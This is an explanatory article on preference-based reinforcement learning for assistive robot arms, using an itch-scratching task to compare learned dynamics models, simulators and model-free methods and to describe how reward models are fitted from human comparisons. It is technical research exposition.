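# Preference-based reinforcement learning for robots with learned dynamics models instead of simulators

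## What the method does and when it is needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person picks the better behaviour from each of many pairs, and an algorithm infers from these choices what the system should aim for, so nobody writes the reward by hand. Some versions for robots also learn a dynamics model, a function fitted to recorded data that predicts the next state of the robot and its surroundings from the current state and action. A computer can use this model to generate behaviours for people to compare without moving the robot.

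*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) studies a simplified, simulated version of a task in which a robot arm scratches an itch for someone who cannot reach it. The state describes the situation at one moment, and here it contains the vector from the tip of the arm to the itch and the force that the tip applies. An action is a command to the arm for one time step. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy (a rollout) produces a trajectory, which is an alternating sequence of states and actions τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). A segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

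The user's preferences about the robot's behaviour are modelled as a reward function r(s, a) over states and actions, which nobody can observe directly. A trajectory's value is the sum of its rewards, J(τ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ), and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected J. In each preference query, the user chooses the better of two trajectories. The algorithm uses these choices to fit a reward model, an approximation of r that gives preferred behaviour higher scores.

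### Why not write the reward, or demonstrate the task?

An engineer could try to write r by hand, adding points for closeness to the itch and subtracting points for pressing too hard. Liu and colleagues did roughly this to run their experiment. They replaced the user with a program, called a synthetic labeller, which preferred trajectories that brought the tip close to the itch and kept the force below a threshold. This is convenient for research because the experimenter can check the result against a known score. But it assumes a known force threshold, which a real user would have to supply, and some users want a firmer touch than others.

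Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, identify four problems with hand-written rewards, all of which apply to scratching an itch. First, the designer must weigh closeness against gentleness, with no obvious way to compare millimetres with newtons. Second, a reward given only for a finished scratch doesn't guide the arm towards it, so the designer has to add hints, which can distort the goal. Third, some outcomes, such as injury, should never happen, but an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite penalty. Fourth, a policy can collect the reward without doing the task. The survey gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that covers up the dirt so that its camera no longer detects any.

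In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a simulated two-legged walker trained on its benchmark's standard hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 comparisons by a human, it walked on both. Lee and colleagues also point out that computing a reward in the physical world requires measurements, for which earlier projects had installed thermal cameras to detect pouring and accelerometers to detect an opening door.

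Demonstrations are the usual alternative, but they suit an assistive arm badly. Users who need the arm because of limited movement may find it hard to demonstrate a task. A carer could steer the arm instead, but would demonstrate their own idea of a good scratch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) observes that people also struggle to demonstrate with a machine that has many joints and an unfamiliar shape, though they may recognise good behaviour when they see it. Liu and colleagues note that existing methods often overfit to the flaws in mediocre demonstrations. Still, even a few poor demonstrations can give the reward model a start.

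### Four sources of behaviour

People can only compare behaviours that already exist, and training the policy requires far more behaviours than people compare. The resources the method needs depend mostly on where those training behaviours come from.

A simulator is hand-built software that computes how the robot and its surroundings move. If a good one exists, it is the natural thing to try. It can produce many rollouts without hurting anyone, and an engineer can usually start it from any state. That matters because Christiano and colleagues put the experience that deep reinforcement learning requires at hundreds or thousands of hours. But the simulator must be accurate in whatever respects the task depends on. If a policy trained in it behaves the same way on the real arm, a learned dynamics model is unnecessary and would probably be a step backwards, because it needs real data and makes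 prediction errors of its own. Scratching is harder to simulate than moving rigid boxes because skin gives, a sleeve slides, and the person shifts in the chair. Liu and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulators, which stood in for the real world and supplied the data for the dynamics model. Anyone who only wanted a policy for that simulated arm could have trained it in the simulator directly.

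An analytic model is a set of equations of motion that an engineer writes for a particular machine. It needs little data, and a planner can search over it directly. It is often enough for an arm moving through free space. The survey describes such work by Jain and colleagues from 2013 and 2015 on 35 household tasks, including carrying a glass of water near a laptop and moving a knife near a person. Their algorithm had to learn which paths people prefer, but it could treat the arm's motion as known. The equations are much harder to write when the outcome depends on contact with something soft or unfamiliar.

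Model-free learning runs the policy on the robot without predicting the outcome. The person compares what actually happened, and the algorithm uses those real rollouts to improve the policy. This avoids model error, and in the scratching case the user can judge the force by feeling it. But learning requires more trials on the robot, so the approach makes sense when the policy has few adjustable parameters and a bad attempt does little harm. In 2015, Kupcsik and colleagues used it to teach a real KUKA arm to hand a bottle to people who were sitting, walking or running. According to the survey by Wirth and colleagues, performance levelled off after about 80 policy updates, although the exact number of preferences remains unclear, and the approach probably does not extend to policies with many parameters. Wirth and colleagues also note that model-free methods, although their learning algorithms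 contain no dynamics model, often need so many policy executions that researchers assume a simulator is available.

A learned dynamics model needs recorded transitions that cover the situations the task will involve, and a way to show predicted states to a person. Force is hard to show because it isn't visible in a video clip, so a user who could feel it in a real trial has to judge an imagined one from a gauge or a number. The synthetic labeller avoids this difficulty because it reads the force directly from the state. The survey also warns that learning a model may take a great many samples and that a planner may exploit small inaccuracies in the model, producing solutions that the real robot cannot carry out.

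How the arm moves does not depend on which user it is helping, so one dynamics model can serve many users, each with a separate reward model. This reuse matters because training the dynamics model takes a lot of data. For the itch task, Liu and colleagues collected 2,500 trajectories to train it, while the model-free method they used for comparison needed 150 in its own exploratory phase. That much data may well not be worth collecting for one user and one task. A learned model looks best when no adequate simulator or equations exist, when trial and error around the user would be slow or risky, when the robot can gather its data somewhere safer, and when several users or tasks will share it.

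### From known dynamics to learned ones

Most of the early work took the dynamics as given. Fürnkranz et al. (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, presented a formal framework based on rollouts, which the later survey lists among the methods that must be able to start the system in any state. This is possible in a simulator but generally not with a robot beside a person. Other groups, including Jain and colleagues, planned over known models.

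In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) objected that methods for continuous control required a known or estimated model, which was often unavailable and hard to learn. Their algorithm instead repeatedly estimates the user's utility function from the preferences so far, improves the policy, runs it to collect new trajectories, and requests new preferences. It limits how far each update can move the policy, which keeps the trajectories varied enough to be worth comparing. In the experiments, the algorithm collected ten trajectories per round and requested only one new preference in each round after the first. A program supplied the preferences using a hidden reward.

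A year later Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks, using clips of one or two seconds instead of whole trajectories. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries, which the researchers themselves answered in under an hour. They trained the policy with "on-policy" algorithms, which learn from fresh experience and then discard it. This is wasteful when experience is hard to collect, but they preferred these algorithms because the reward model keeps changing during training, which makes the scores on old experience outdated.

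Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE, which Liu and colleagues later used as their model-free baseline, to waste fewer queries and less experience. Comparing the aimless movements of an untrained policy teaches the reward model very little, so before any queries, PEBBLE trains the policy on an exploration bonus, log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖, where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th nearest neighbour of state s among the states visited so far. The bonus is larger for states far from earlier ones, which leads the policy to visit a wider range of states. PEBBLE then asks a teacher to compare pairs of segments, favouring pairs for which the predicted choice is close to even, and fits an ensemble of three reward models to the answers. The policy next trains on both old and new experience, which PEBBLE can reuse because it rescores all stored experience whenever the reward model changes. Comparison and policy training then alternate.

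On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward, using 1,400 answers from a synthetic labeller. The tests with people were smaller. Lee and colleagues acted as the human trainers themselves, spent at most an hour on each experiment, and taught a backflip with 50 queries. That is far fewer than the earlier 900, but the comparison is not controlled. In both cases, the robots were simulated and the people answering had designed the algorithm.

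PEBBLE reuses past experience but still has to collect it from the environment. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) had already used a learned dynamics model to synthesise behaviours for simulated users, who labelled each step instead of choosing between two trajectories. In 2023, Liu and colleagues combined learned dynamics with pairwise comparisons. They report that their method, MoP-RL, learns from fewer additional rollouts than PEBBLE once the dynamics model has been learned.

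### The procedure and its three costs

In outline the procedure has five steps:

1. The robot moves at random, or under an exploration bonus, and records each state, action and next state.
2. The algorithm fits the dynamics model to these records.
3. A planner proposes sequences of actions, the dynamics model predicts where each would lead, and the reward model scores the imagined trajectories.
4. The algorithm selects pairs of imagined trajectories, the person chooses between them, and the algorithm refits the reward model.
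5. The robot executes the start of the best plan and the planner plans again from the state that results. Steps 3 to 5 repeat.

MoP-RL fits the dynamics model once, before the first query. Repeating step 4 matters more, because new behaviour requires new judgements. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their queries at the start of training, the policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

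Training a robot from human preferences takes real interaction and human time, and it carries safety risks. The usual estimates of these demands come from simulated work. For their Atari game experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated about $25 of computing for a day's training and about $36 of labour for 5,000 answers at the US minimum wage. They described interaction with the environment as often "radically cheaper" than interaction with people. That reasoning doesn't hold for a physical arm, because an hour of experience takes an hour, wears the hardware, and usually requires somebody to stand by to stop it.

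Human time is easier to measure, since contractors in the same study took three to five seconds to answer an average query. A learned model could reduce the total time by supplying many imagined pairs from which to choose an informative one, or increase it if people have to judge behaviour that the real robot would never produce.

Unsafe events are the hardest to count. The robot does not move in step 4, so asking a person about a reckless scratching motion harms nobody. It does move in steps 1 and 5, and an arm exploring at random beside a person may be more dangerous than one following a half-trained policy. Liu and colleagues aim to find the best policy with as little environment interaction and as few human answers as possible, but this aim does not account for harm separately. Fewer rollouts mean fewer accidents only if the remaining rollouts are no riskier than those they replace.

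## Collecting data and training the dynamics model

A dynamics model learns from transitions, the recorded steps from one state to the next. It can fill in gaps between similar transitions, but its predictions about very different ones are close to guesses. The first choice is therefore how the robot should behave while it collects data.

### Where the data come from

The simplest way to collect data is to have the robot act at random. In one of the two methods that Liu and colleagues use, the robot draws each command uniformly from all those available and repeats this from a range of starting states. This needs no operator and no existing policy. But random movements largely cancel out, so the robot doesn't get far. Suppose each command moves the tip of the scratching arm 1 cm in a random direction. After 100 commands, the tip will typically be about 10 cm from where it started, whereas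 100 commands in a straight line would carry it a metre. Steady contact with the skin takes many coordinated commands in a row, so it would rarely appear in the data.

The other method rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar states, using a technique called random network distillation (RND):

1. An engineer creates two neural networks that each turn a state into a list of numbers. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network starts with different weights.
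2. When the robot visits a state, both networks process it. The squared difference between their outputs is the bonus for that state.
3. Training adjusts the predictor to match the target on the visited states. The difference shrinks for those states and similar ones, but tends to stay large elsewhere.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to collect as much bonus as possible, which sends the robot towards states where the predictor is still wrong. As those states become familiar, the bonus fades and the policy moves on.
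5. The robot records every transition along the way, and the dynamics model trains on these records.

RND usually reaches a wider range of states than random action, and it needs no task reward. But its bonus depends only on the state, so an untried action in a familiar state gets no bonus unless it leads somewhere new. The bonus can also be low in states where the dynamics model still predicts the next state poorly. Pressing hard into someone's skin is novel, so the bonus would encourage it, and a robot working near a person would need a separate limit on force.

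A human operator can steer the robot away from new situations that are dangerous. For *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) hired contractors to steer an agent around a simulated 3D arena. The agent's task was to collect apples and, in one version, to avoid falling off the edge. The contractors recorded 15,000 trajectories, or about 10 million frames, in 160 person-hours. The researchers told them to explore the arena instead of simply collecting apples, because the model had to cover more than the direct route. The keyboard allowed only a few fixed commands, so the software randomly varied the size of each movement to cover the full range that a planner might later choose.

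The dynamics model may not need examples of accidents, which careful driving leaves out. The contractors made some mistakes, so Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state and repeated the whole training procedure. The agent's safety in testing did not change significantly. This is probably because the contractors' feedback also penalised being close to the edge, and safe trajectories still show the agent approaching it. This would help less with a danger that gives no visible warning, such as a sore patch under a sleeve.

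Existing logs avoid the need to collect new data, but they cover only what the robot was doing at the time. Logs from an expert policy contain many good scratches and few bad ones, so they provide little evidence about what a clumsy command would do. *World4RL* (2025) addresses this by training its world model on a mix of data. For each simulated manipulation task, it used 50 expert demonstrations, 150 rollouts of a policy that imitated the experts, and 30 random rollouts.

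*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025, earlier titled *Offline Robotic World Model*) directly compares data sources. Its dynamics model, RWM-U, was trained on four kinds of simulated data: random behaviour, a partly trained policy, a fully trained policy, and a mixture from different stages of training. Policies trained in the resulting models, for an arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, generally performed better when the data was of higher quality. The mixture gave the best results, closely followed by data from the fully trained policy. However, the mixture came from training a policy on a hand-written reward for the same kind of task. Anyone who uses preferences because they cannot write the reward will not have such data for the new task, although data from related tasks may help.

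The same project also shows how a physical robot can gather data with little supervision. The ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, walked under an existing policy while software drew random velocity commands. Before each command, the software predicted where the robot would end up. If that position was outside a rectangular boundary, it drew another command, and after several failed attempts it sent the robot back towards the centre. An operator could move the boundary with a joystick. This method produced about 200,000 transitions in roughly an hour, but it required a policy that could already walk.

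### What the network predicts

When the state is a short list of measurements, a plain neural network is often enough. Liu and colleagues train theirs to output the change in state, d(s, a), and add it to the current state:

f(s, a) = s + d(s, a)

The training procedure minimises the squared error over all recorded transitions, plus a small penalty on large network weights φ:

L(φ) = Σ ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖² + λ‖φ‖²

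Here s′ is the recorded next state and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It makes sense to predict the change in state because a robot that records 50 times a second barely moves between records, so a network that outputs the whole next state can score well by copying the current one. Predicting the change focuses training on what the action did.

Liu and colleagues also normalise the data, shifting and scaling each dimension to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Otherwise, the choice of units would affect how much each error counts. Suppose the tip's position typically varies by 0.1 metres and its force by 5 newtons. Errors of one tenth of the typical variation are then 0.01 metres and 0.5 newtons. Their squares are 0.0001 and 0.25, so the force error would count 2,500 times as much. After normalisation they count equally, but equal weight is still arbitrary, because a given error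 in force may matter far more to the user than the corresponding error in position.

Squared error also works poorly when the same action can have different outcomes. If the tip sometimes slides over a fold of fabric and sometimes catches on it, the prediction with the lowest expected error is an average of the two, which may never happen. A probabilistic network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension. The usual loss for one dimension is ½[(s′ − μ)²/σ² + log σ²]. A larger σ reduces the first term but increases the second, so the loss is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the error. The network can represent a wide spread of outcomes this way, but a single bell curve cannot represent sliding and catching as two separate outcomes.

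The standard deviation represents randomness in the world, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. It isn't a reliable sign that the network lacks data. To detect a lack of data, engineers train several networks, called an ensemble, usually with different initial weights or different samples of the data, and measure how much their predictions differ. RWM-U uses five. Suppose five networks predict forces of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 newtons for one command, and 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 newtons for another. Both sets average 2 newtons, but the standard deviation across the networks is about 0.06 for the first command and 1.4 for the second. The wide disagreement on the second suggests epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. Liu and colleagues fit a single dynamics network, so they can't measure this kind of disagreement.

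A single state may also leave out information needed for the prediction, such as whether a foot is slipping. *Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) therefore uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. The model, on which RWM-U is based, takes in the previous 32 observations and actions, or 0.64 seconds of movement. During training, it also learns to predict contacts with the ground, using contact data from the simulator.

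Camera images require larger models because each one contains thousands of values, most of them irrelevant to the task. In one common design, an encoder compresses the image into a latent state, a shorter list of numbers. A recurrent network predicts the next latent state from its memory and the action, and a decoder turns latent states back into images. During training, the model computes each latent state twice, once with the new image and once without it, and the loss penalizes the difference between the two. Imagined rollouts have no new images, so the model uses the states computed without them. DreamerV2, a widely used world model, works this way.

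Other designs are primarily video predictors, which generate the next frame from recent frames and the robot's action. For image observations, Liu and colleagues adapted an existing one, Stochastic Video Generation with a Learned Prior. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, also compress the images first, but decode them more carefully. Both their predictor and their decoder are consistency models, generative networks that can turn noise into a clear result in very few steps, so the model can produce 15 frames a second on one consumer graphics card.

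Picture quality matters for preference learning because a person has to judge the decoded video, whereas a planner can work entirely with latent states. If the decoder blurs the gap between the arm and the skin, the person cannot tell a light touch from a near miss, even if the latent state contains the difference.

### One-step and multi-step training

Liu and colleagues' loss measures the error of one-step predictions, each made from a recorded state. But in a rollout, the model starts each prediction from its previous one, so errors carry over into later steps.

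Suppose the model adds a new error of 1 mm to the tip's position at every step, always in the same direction, and each step multiplies the existing error by a constant g. After n steps the error in millimetres is 1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹, which equals n if g = 1 and (gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1) otherwise.

| Assumption | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors shrink by 10% per step (g = 0.9) | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm | 10 mm |
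| Errors persist unchanged (g = 1) | 10 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| Errors grow by 5% per step (g = 1.05) | 12.6 mm | 209 mm | 2,610 mm |

All three models would get the same score on a one-step test. The first row resembles an arm whose controller keeps pulling it towards a set position. The last is closer to a robot losing its balance, where a small tilt leads to a larger one. An error of 2.6 metres is longer than most robot arms, so the prediction is useless by then. If g were 1 and the errors pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the typical error after 100 steps would be about 10 mm instead of 100 mm. The calculation assumes that the model adds the same error at every step, but in practice the new errors often get larger as the predicted states drift away from the training data.

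Multi-step training exposes the model to its own mistakes. Li and colleagues start from a recorded history, let the model predict N steps using its own outputs, and compare each prediction with the record. Leaving aside a similar term for contacts, the loss for one starting point is:

L = (1/N) Σₖ αᵏ · error(ŝₜ₊ₖ, sₜ₊ₖ), for k = 1 to N

The hat marks a prediction, and α can reduce the weight of later steps. Li and colleagues set N to 8 and α to 1, so all eight steps count equally. With N = 1 the formula reduces to one-step training, often called teacher forcing.

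Li and colleagues compared one-step and multi-step training on the same network across simulated arms, four-legged robots and humanoids. Multi-step training led to much lower errors over long rollouts. The network trained this way also beat several other architectures, but those had used one-step training. When Li and colleagues trained a Dreamer-style recurrent model with the multi-step loss too, it performed about as well as their own. This suggests that much of the advantage came from the loss rather than the network design.

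Multi-step training is slower than one-step training because the model must finish each prediction before it can begin the next, whereas one-step training can process many steps in parallel. Li and colleagues found that increasing N kept improving accuracy but made training considerably longer, and that transformers, another common type of network, ran out of graphics memory. Eight steps cover only 0.16 seconds, but the researchers then trained policies on rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

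Rahtz and colleagues also used a multi-step loss, comparing predicted and real pixels several steps ahead. Wang and colleagues trained only on the next frame, which takes less computation, but added a little noise to the earlier frames given to the model. The model then learns to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs, as it must in a rollout. They report stable video for more than ten minutes, though stable video can still show the wrong outcome.

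### Checks before asking anyone to compare

Engineers should first measure the model's multi-step error on data it has not trained on. They should hold out whole trajectories, because neighbouring transitions are so alike that a random split would put near-copies of the test data in the training set. In the test, the model starts from a recorded state, receives the recorded actions and predicts what follows. The test should run for at least as long as the clips people will see. Wang and colleagues compared their model with four others over 192 steps, or 19.2 seconds. Its mean squared error, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, was 0.005, compared with 0.012 for the best alternative.

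Such averages can hide the errors that matter. Suppose the arm touches the skin in 20 of 1,000 test transitions. If a model predicts the force perfectly in free air but is wrong by 3 newtons during every contact, its average error is only 0.06 newtons. Similarly, a small object covering 10 by 10 pixels takes up about 0.6% of a 128 by 128 image, the size Wang and colleagues use. If the object vanished from the prediction and each of its pixels were wrong by 0.5, the mean squared error would rise by only about 0.0015. That is less than a third of their model's average, but the prediction would be useless for a task that involves picking up the object. It is therefore better to report errors separately for contact, for the objects that matter and for the worst cases.

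*Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model* (Han and Yilmaz, 2026) provides a related example from a simulated tabletop benchmark. Han and Yilmaz trained a version of DreamerV2 on six hours of recorded play and had it also predict the action between two consecutive images, so that the encoder would keep details that respond to the robot's actions. Image quality hardly changed, with a signal-to-noise score of 22.1 decibels against 21.7 for the standard version. But after further training inside the models, policies succeeded 92.8% of the time with the new version and 79.8% with the standard one, a difference that would have been hard to predict from the image score alone. The policies took the latent states as input, so part of the gain may come from more useful inputs rather than better predictions.

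Ensemble disagreement is a second check, and unlike prediction error, it doesn't require knowing what really happened. Engineers can calculate it for any imagined trajectory, including those they intend to show people. They should first test on held-out data whether disagreement is high where errors are high. In RWM-U the two were strongly correlated over long rollouts, while the estimate of randomness in the environment stayed low. Engineers could then discard trajectories whose disagreement exceeds a threshold. However, agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error. If every recording shows bare skin, all five networks may make the same wrong prediction about a sleeve. Held-out data from the same recordings would not reveal this error either, and a planner may choose trajectories containing such errors because the errors raise the predicted reward.

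The third check is whether people can judge the predicted video. Rahtz and colleagues say that meaningful feedback required high-quality rollouts, and show that their predictions stayed coherent over many steps, even when a gate opened. Their contractors judged 50-step clips by drawing a curve of how good each moment was, based mostly on distance to the nearest apple. The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average, which suggests that the clips were clear enough to judge this way. Predicted video may be less useful for judging contact force, which is harder to see than distance to an apple.

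Wang and colleagues offer another kind of indirect evidence. People controlled an imagined robot in a learned model in real time, seeing only its predicted images, and produced demonstrations good enough to train real robots. A more direct test for preference learning would be to take held-out pairs of real clips, generate the model's version of each clip, and ask people to compare the clips in both the real and predicted pairs. If their preferences change more often between the real and predicted versions than when they see the same real pair twice, the model is distorting their answers. This test needs only a few dozen recordings and could prevent many wasted queries.

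### Results on physical robots

Physical robots can learn a world model without a simulator. *DayDreamer* (2022) trained four robots this way, each learning online from its own experience and improving its policy in imagined rollouts. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023) began with data already recorded on a real robot, then updated the model with new experience. Both methods relied on the robot collecting more data as it learned, which gave them a chance to correct the model's mistakes.

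Some recent results on legged robots with learned dynamics models still depend on simulators. Li and colleagues first trained their model on six million simulated transitions, then refined it with data from a single simulated robot. They deployed a policy trained in the model directly on real hardware, and it scored 0.90 for following velocity commands. A standard model-free policy reached the same score after 250 million simulated transitions. The learned model greatly reduced the number of transitions, but they still came from a physics simulator. Li and colleagues avoided training on the real robot because the half-trained policies failed more than 20 times on average during online learning. Their manipulation tasks did not need the initial training, which is encouraging for robot arms.

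RWM-U goes further by including real recordings. The dataset is fixed, so the robot cannot collect more when the model turns out to be wrong. The experiment on the ANYmal D kept the total at one million transitions and varied how many were real:

| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
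| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that collected the data scored 0.79, and a model-free policy trained in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88. Adding a modest amount of real data helped, and the best mixture slightly outperformed the simulator-trained policy, but larger shares of real data lowered the score. The paper attributes this to the real recordings containing few falls and other risky events, which gives the model less chance to learn about failure. That is plausible, but the experiment removed simulated data whenever it added real data, so the loss of simulated data could also explain the drop. The source of the larger real portions is also unclear, since the paper reports collecting only about 200,000 transitions in total. The paper did not test real data alone, so the result doesn't show that RWM-U could work without a simulator.

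Wang and colleagues come closer to showing that for manipulation. For each of six tasks on a real two-armed robot, including packing a box and threading a rope through clips, one person spent around six hours recording about 600 episodes of play. Each episode lasted 20 seconds, which gives a little over three hours of movement per task. The model learned from these recordings without a physics simulator. The researchers made this easier by restricting some of the robot's movements, for example to a flat plane when pushing a T-shaped block.

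They then trained policies on 100 demonstrations per task, collected either on the real robot or inside the model. Diffusion Policy scored 87.9% on average with demonstrations from the model and 90.3% with real ones. ACT scored 76.2% with demonstrations from the model and 73.6% with real ones. A third policy did worse with demonstrations from the model, scoring 73.1% against 88.8%. Each real-world result came from only ten trials per task, so small differences are weak evidence.

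When Wang and colleagues ran the same policies in the model and on the robot, the scores in the two settings correlated at between 0.85 and 0.99 across four tasks. In three of the four, scores were slightly higher in the model. A model this accurate could probably rank behaviours correctly when they differ widely, which is much of what a preference query requires. But the starting positions came from the same distribution as the training data, and the policies imitated human demonstrations. A planner that searches for whatever a reward model scores highly is more likely to reach states unlike those in the training data.

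## Learning a reward from human comparisons

A dynamics model predicts the result of an action, and the reward model estimates how much the user would like that result. Since the user only chooses one option from each pair, the training algorithm needs a rule that relates each choice to numerical scores.

### From choices to scores

The usual rule is one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let r̂(s, a) be the reward model's score for one step and Ĵ(τ) the sum of its scores over a trajectory τ, called the predicted return. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the user prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is:

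P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp Ĵ(τ₁) / [exp Ĵ(τ₁) + exp Ĵ(τ₂)]

The probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another depends only on the difference between their returns. With equal returns, it is 50%. The trajectory with the higher return is preferred 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 99.3% when it is 5. Under this model, people are therefore inconsistent about close calls and nearly always right about clear ones.

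Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each choice the user actually made:

L = −Σ log P(chosen ≻ rejected)

Suppose the reward model predicts returns of 4 and 3 for two imagined scratches. It then gives a 73% chance that the user prefers the first. If the user chooses the first, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the user chooses the second, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, which widens the gap between the two returns if the user agrees with the model's prediction and narrows it if the user disagrees. The size of the loss gradient with respect to this gap equals the probability the model gave to the rejected option, so the gradient is almost three times as large for the unexpected answer (0.73) as for the expected one (0.27).

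### What comparisons leave open

Many reward functions fit the same answers equally well. Adding a constant c to the score of every step raises the returns of two 50-step segments by 50c each, so the predicted choice stays the same. The constant does affect the prediction when the segments differ in length. If one has 50 steps and the other 40, adding 0.1 per step changes the difference in returns by 1, enough to raise the predicted probability of choosing the longer segment from 50% to 73%.

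Adding a constant to the learned reward is harmless if the robot always plans the same number of steps ahead. But if the robot can end the task early, a reward that is negative everywhere encourages it to stop, and one that is positive everywhere encourages it to delay finishing. Comparing segments of equal length can also hide a real preference. A user who only wants the task finished quickly has no reason to prefer either of two segments in which the arm never finishes.

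Doubling every score keeps the ranking of behaviours but makes the predicted choices more certain, so the consistency of the labeller's answers gives some information about the scale of the scores. A synthetic labeller that never errs is perfectly consistent, so the loss can keep falling as the scores grow. PEBBLE ends its reward network with a tanh function, which prevents this by keeping each step's score between −1 and 1.

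Users also compare whole segments, while the reward model has to score single steps. If a user prefers a clip in which the arm approaches slowly and then scratches gently, the choice alone does not show which part they liked. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. More comparisons can separate the two, for example by including a clip with a slow approach and a hard scratch. Comparisons alone can't show that the best behaviour so far is good enough, because a user can rank scratches even when all of them are unpleasant.

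### Reward ensembles and image sequences

As with dynamics models, engineers train an ensemble of reward models to see which predictions the data support. Suppose three networks each predict a 50% chance that the user will prefer one scratch to another. Their agreement suggests that the user would find the two scratches about equally good. For a different pair, the networks predict 95%, 50% and 5%. The average is still 50%, but the wide spread suggests that the user's answers so far are not enough to predict which scratch they will prefer. Liu and colleagues use the spread to estimate how much the reward model would learn from a new answer.

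Comparing the networks' predicted choices is a better measure of disagreement than comparing their raw scores, because each network's scores may be shifted by a different constant. The networks can agree and still be wrong, as dynamics models can.

A single camera frame does not show how fast the arm is moving or what it did a second ago. For image input, Liu and colleagues replace the step-by-step reward with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which reads the sequence of images and passes its final output to an ordinary network that predicts the reward. The predicted reward can then depend on motion, but the network also has many more visual details to associate with the user's choices.

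### Starting from poor demonstrations

Before the first answer, a reward model's scores are arbitrary, and so are the behaviours that a planner finds with it. To get a rough start from a few poor demonstrations, Brown, Goo and Niekum designed D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), which creates preferences automatically by making a copy of the demonstrator progressively worse. The original version runs these worsened copies in the real environment. Liu and colleagues moved it into the learned dynamics model:

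1. A person records a few demonstrations. Liu and colleagues used two for a simple maze and ten for a maze seen through images.
2. The algorithm trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. This is called behaviour cloning.
3. The dynamics model predicts what the clone would do with increasing amounts of noise. At each step the clone takes a random action with probability ε and its own action otherwise. With ε = 0.2, about 20 of 100 commands are random.
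4. For two imagined rollouts from the same starting state, the algorithm records a preference for the one with the lower ε. It also ranks every demonstration above every rollout of the clone.
5. The reward model trains on these artificial preferences with the usual cross-entropy loss. The user's real answers then refine it.

The resulting reward can produce better behaviour than the demonstrations. If less noise consistently brings the tip closer to the itch, the reward model may learn that closer is better and give its highest score to a position the demonstrator never quite reached. The noisy rollouts need no robot time and don't expose the user to a flailing arm. In both mazes, pre-training also raised the success rate for a given number of queries and training rollouts.

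All this assumes that noise makes the behaviour worse, which is not always true. If the demonstrator pressed too hard throughout, random commands would keep breaking contact with the skin, so the noisier rollouts would be gentler. The reward model would then learn from the ranking to favour pressing hard. Some noise may also help a clone that is stuck against the wall of a maze, because a random move can free it. At high noise levels the ranking is close to arbitrary, since a rollout with 80% random actions looks much like one with 100%.

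Using the method inside a dynamics model adds another risk. The demonstrations are real and the clone's rollouts are imagined, so a reward model that sees images could satisfy the rule that demonstrations rank highest by learning to score sharp frames above blurred ones. Liu and colleagues did not test how many real answers it takes to undo a wrong ranking. They cite evidence from Chen and colleagues that ranking by noise biases the reward, but the alternative Chen and colleagues proposed needs many rollouts in the real environment.

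### Rewards that encode consequences

Demonstrations can reduce the number of comparisons people need to answer. So can the robot's unlabelled experience, which is usually far more plentiful. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* that people judge outcomes, while a standard reward model scores each state and action without representing what happens next. Their method, REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), trains the reward network to predict the consequences of actions as well as preferences.

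One part of the network encodes the state, another encodes the action, and a third merges them into a joint representation. A single linear layer predicts the encoding of the next state from this representation, and training compares the prediction with the encoding of the state that actually followed. The layer is kept simple so that the representation has to contain the information about the action's consequences. Another linear layer predicts the reward from the same representation and is trained on the user's answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. If two different commands both leave the tip resting lightly on the skin, they should get similar representations, so an answer about one also affects the predicted reward of the other.

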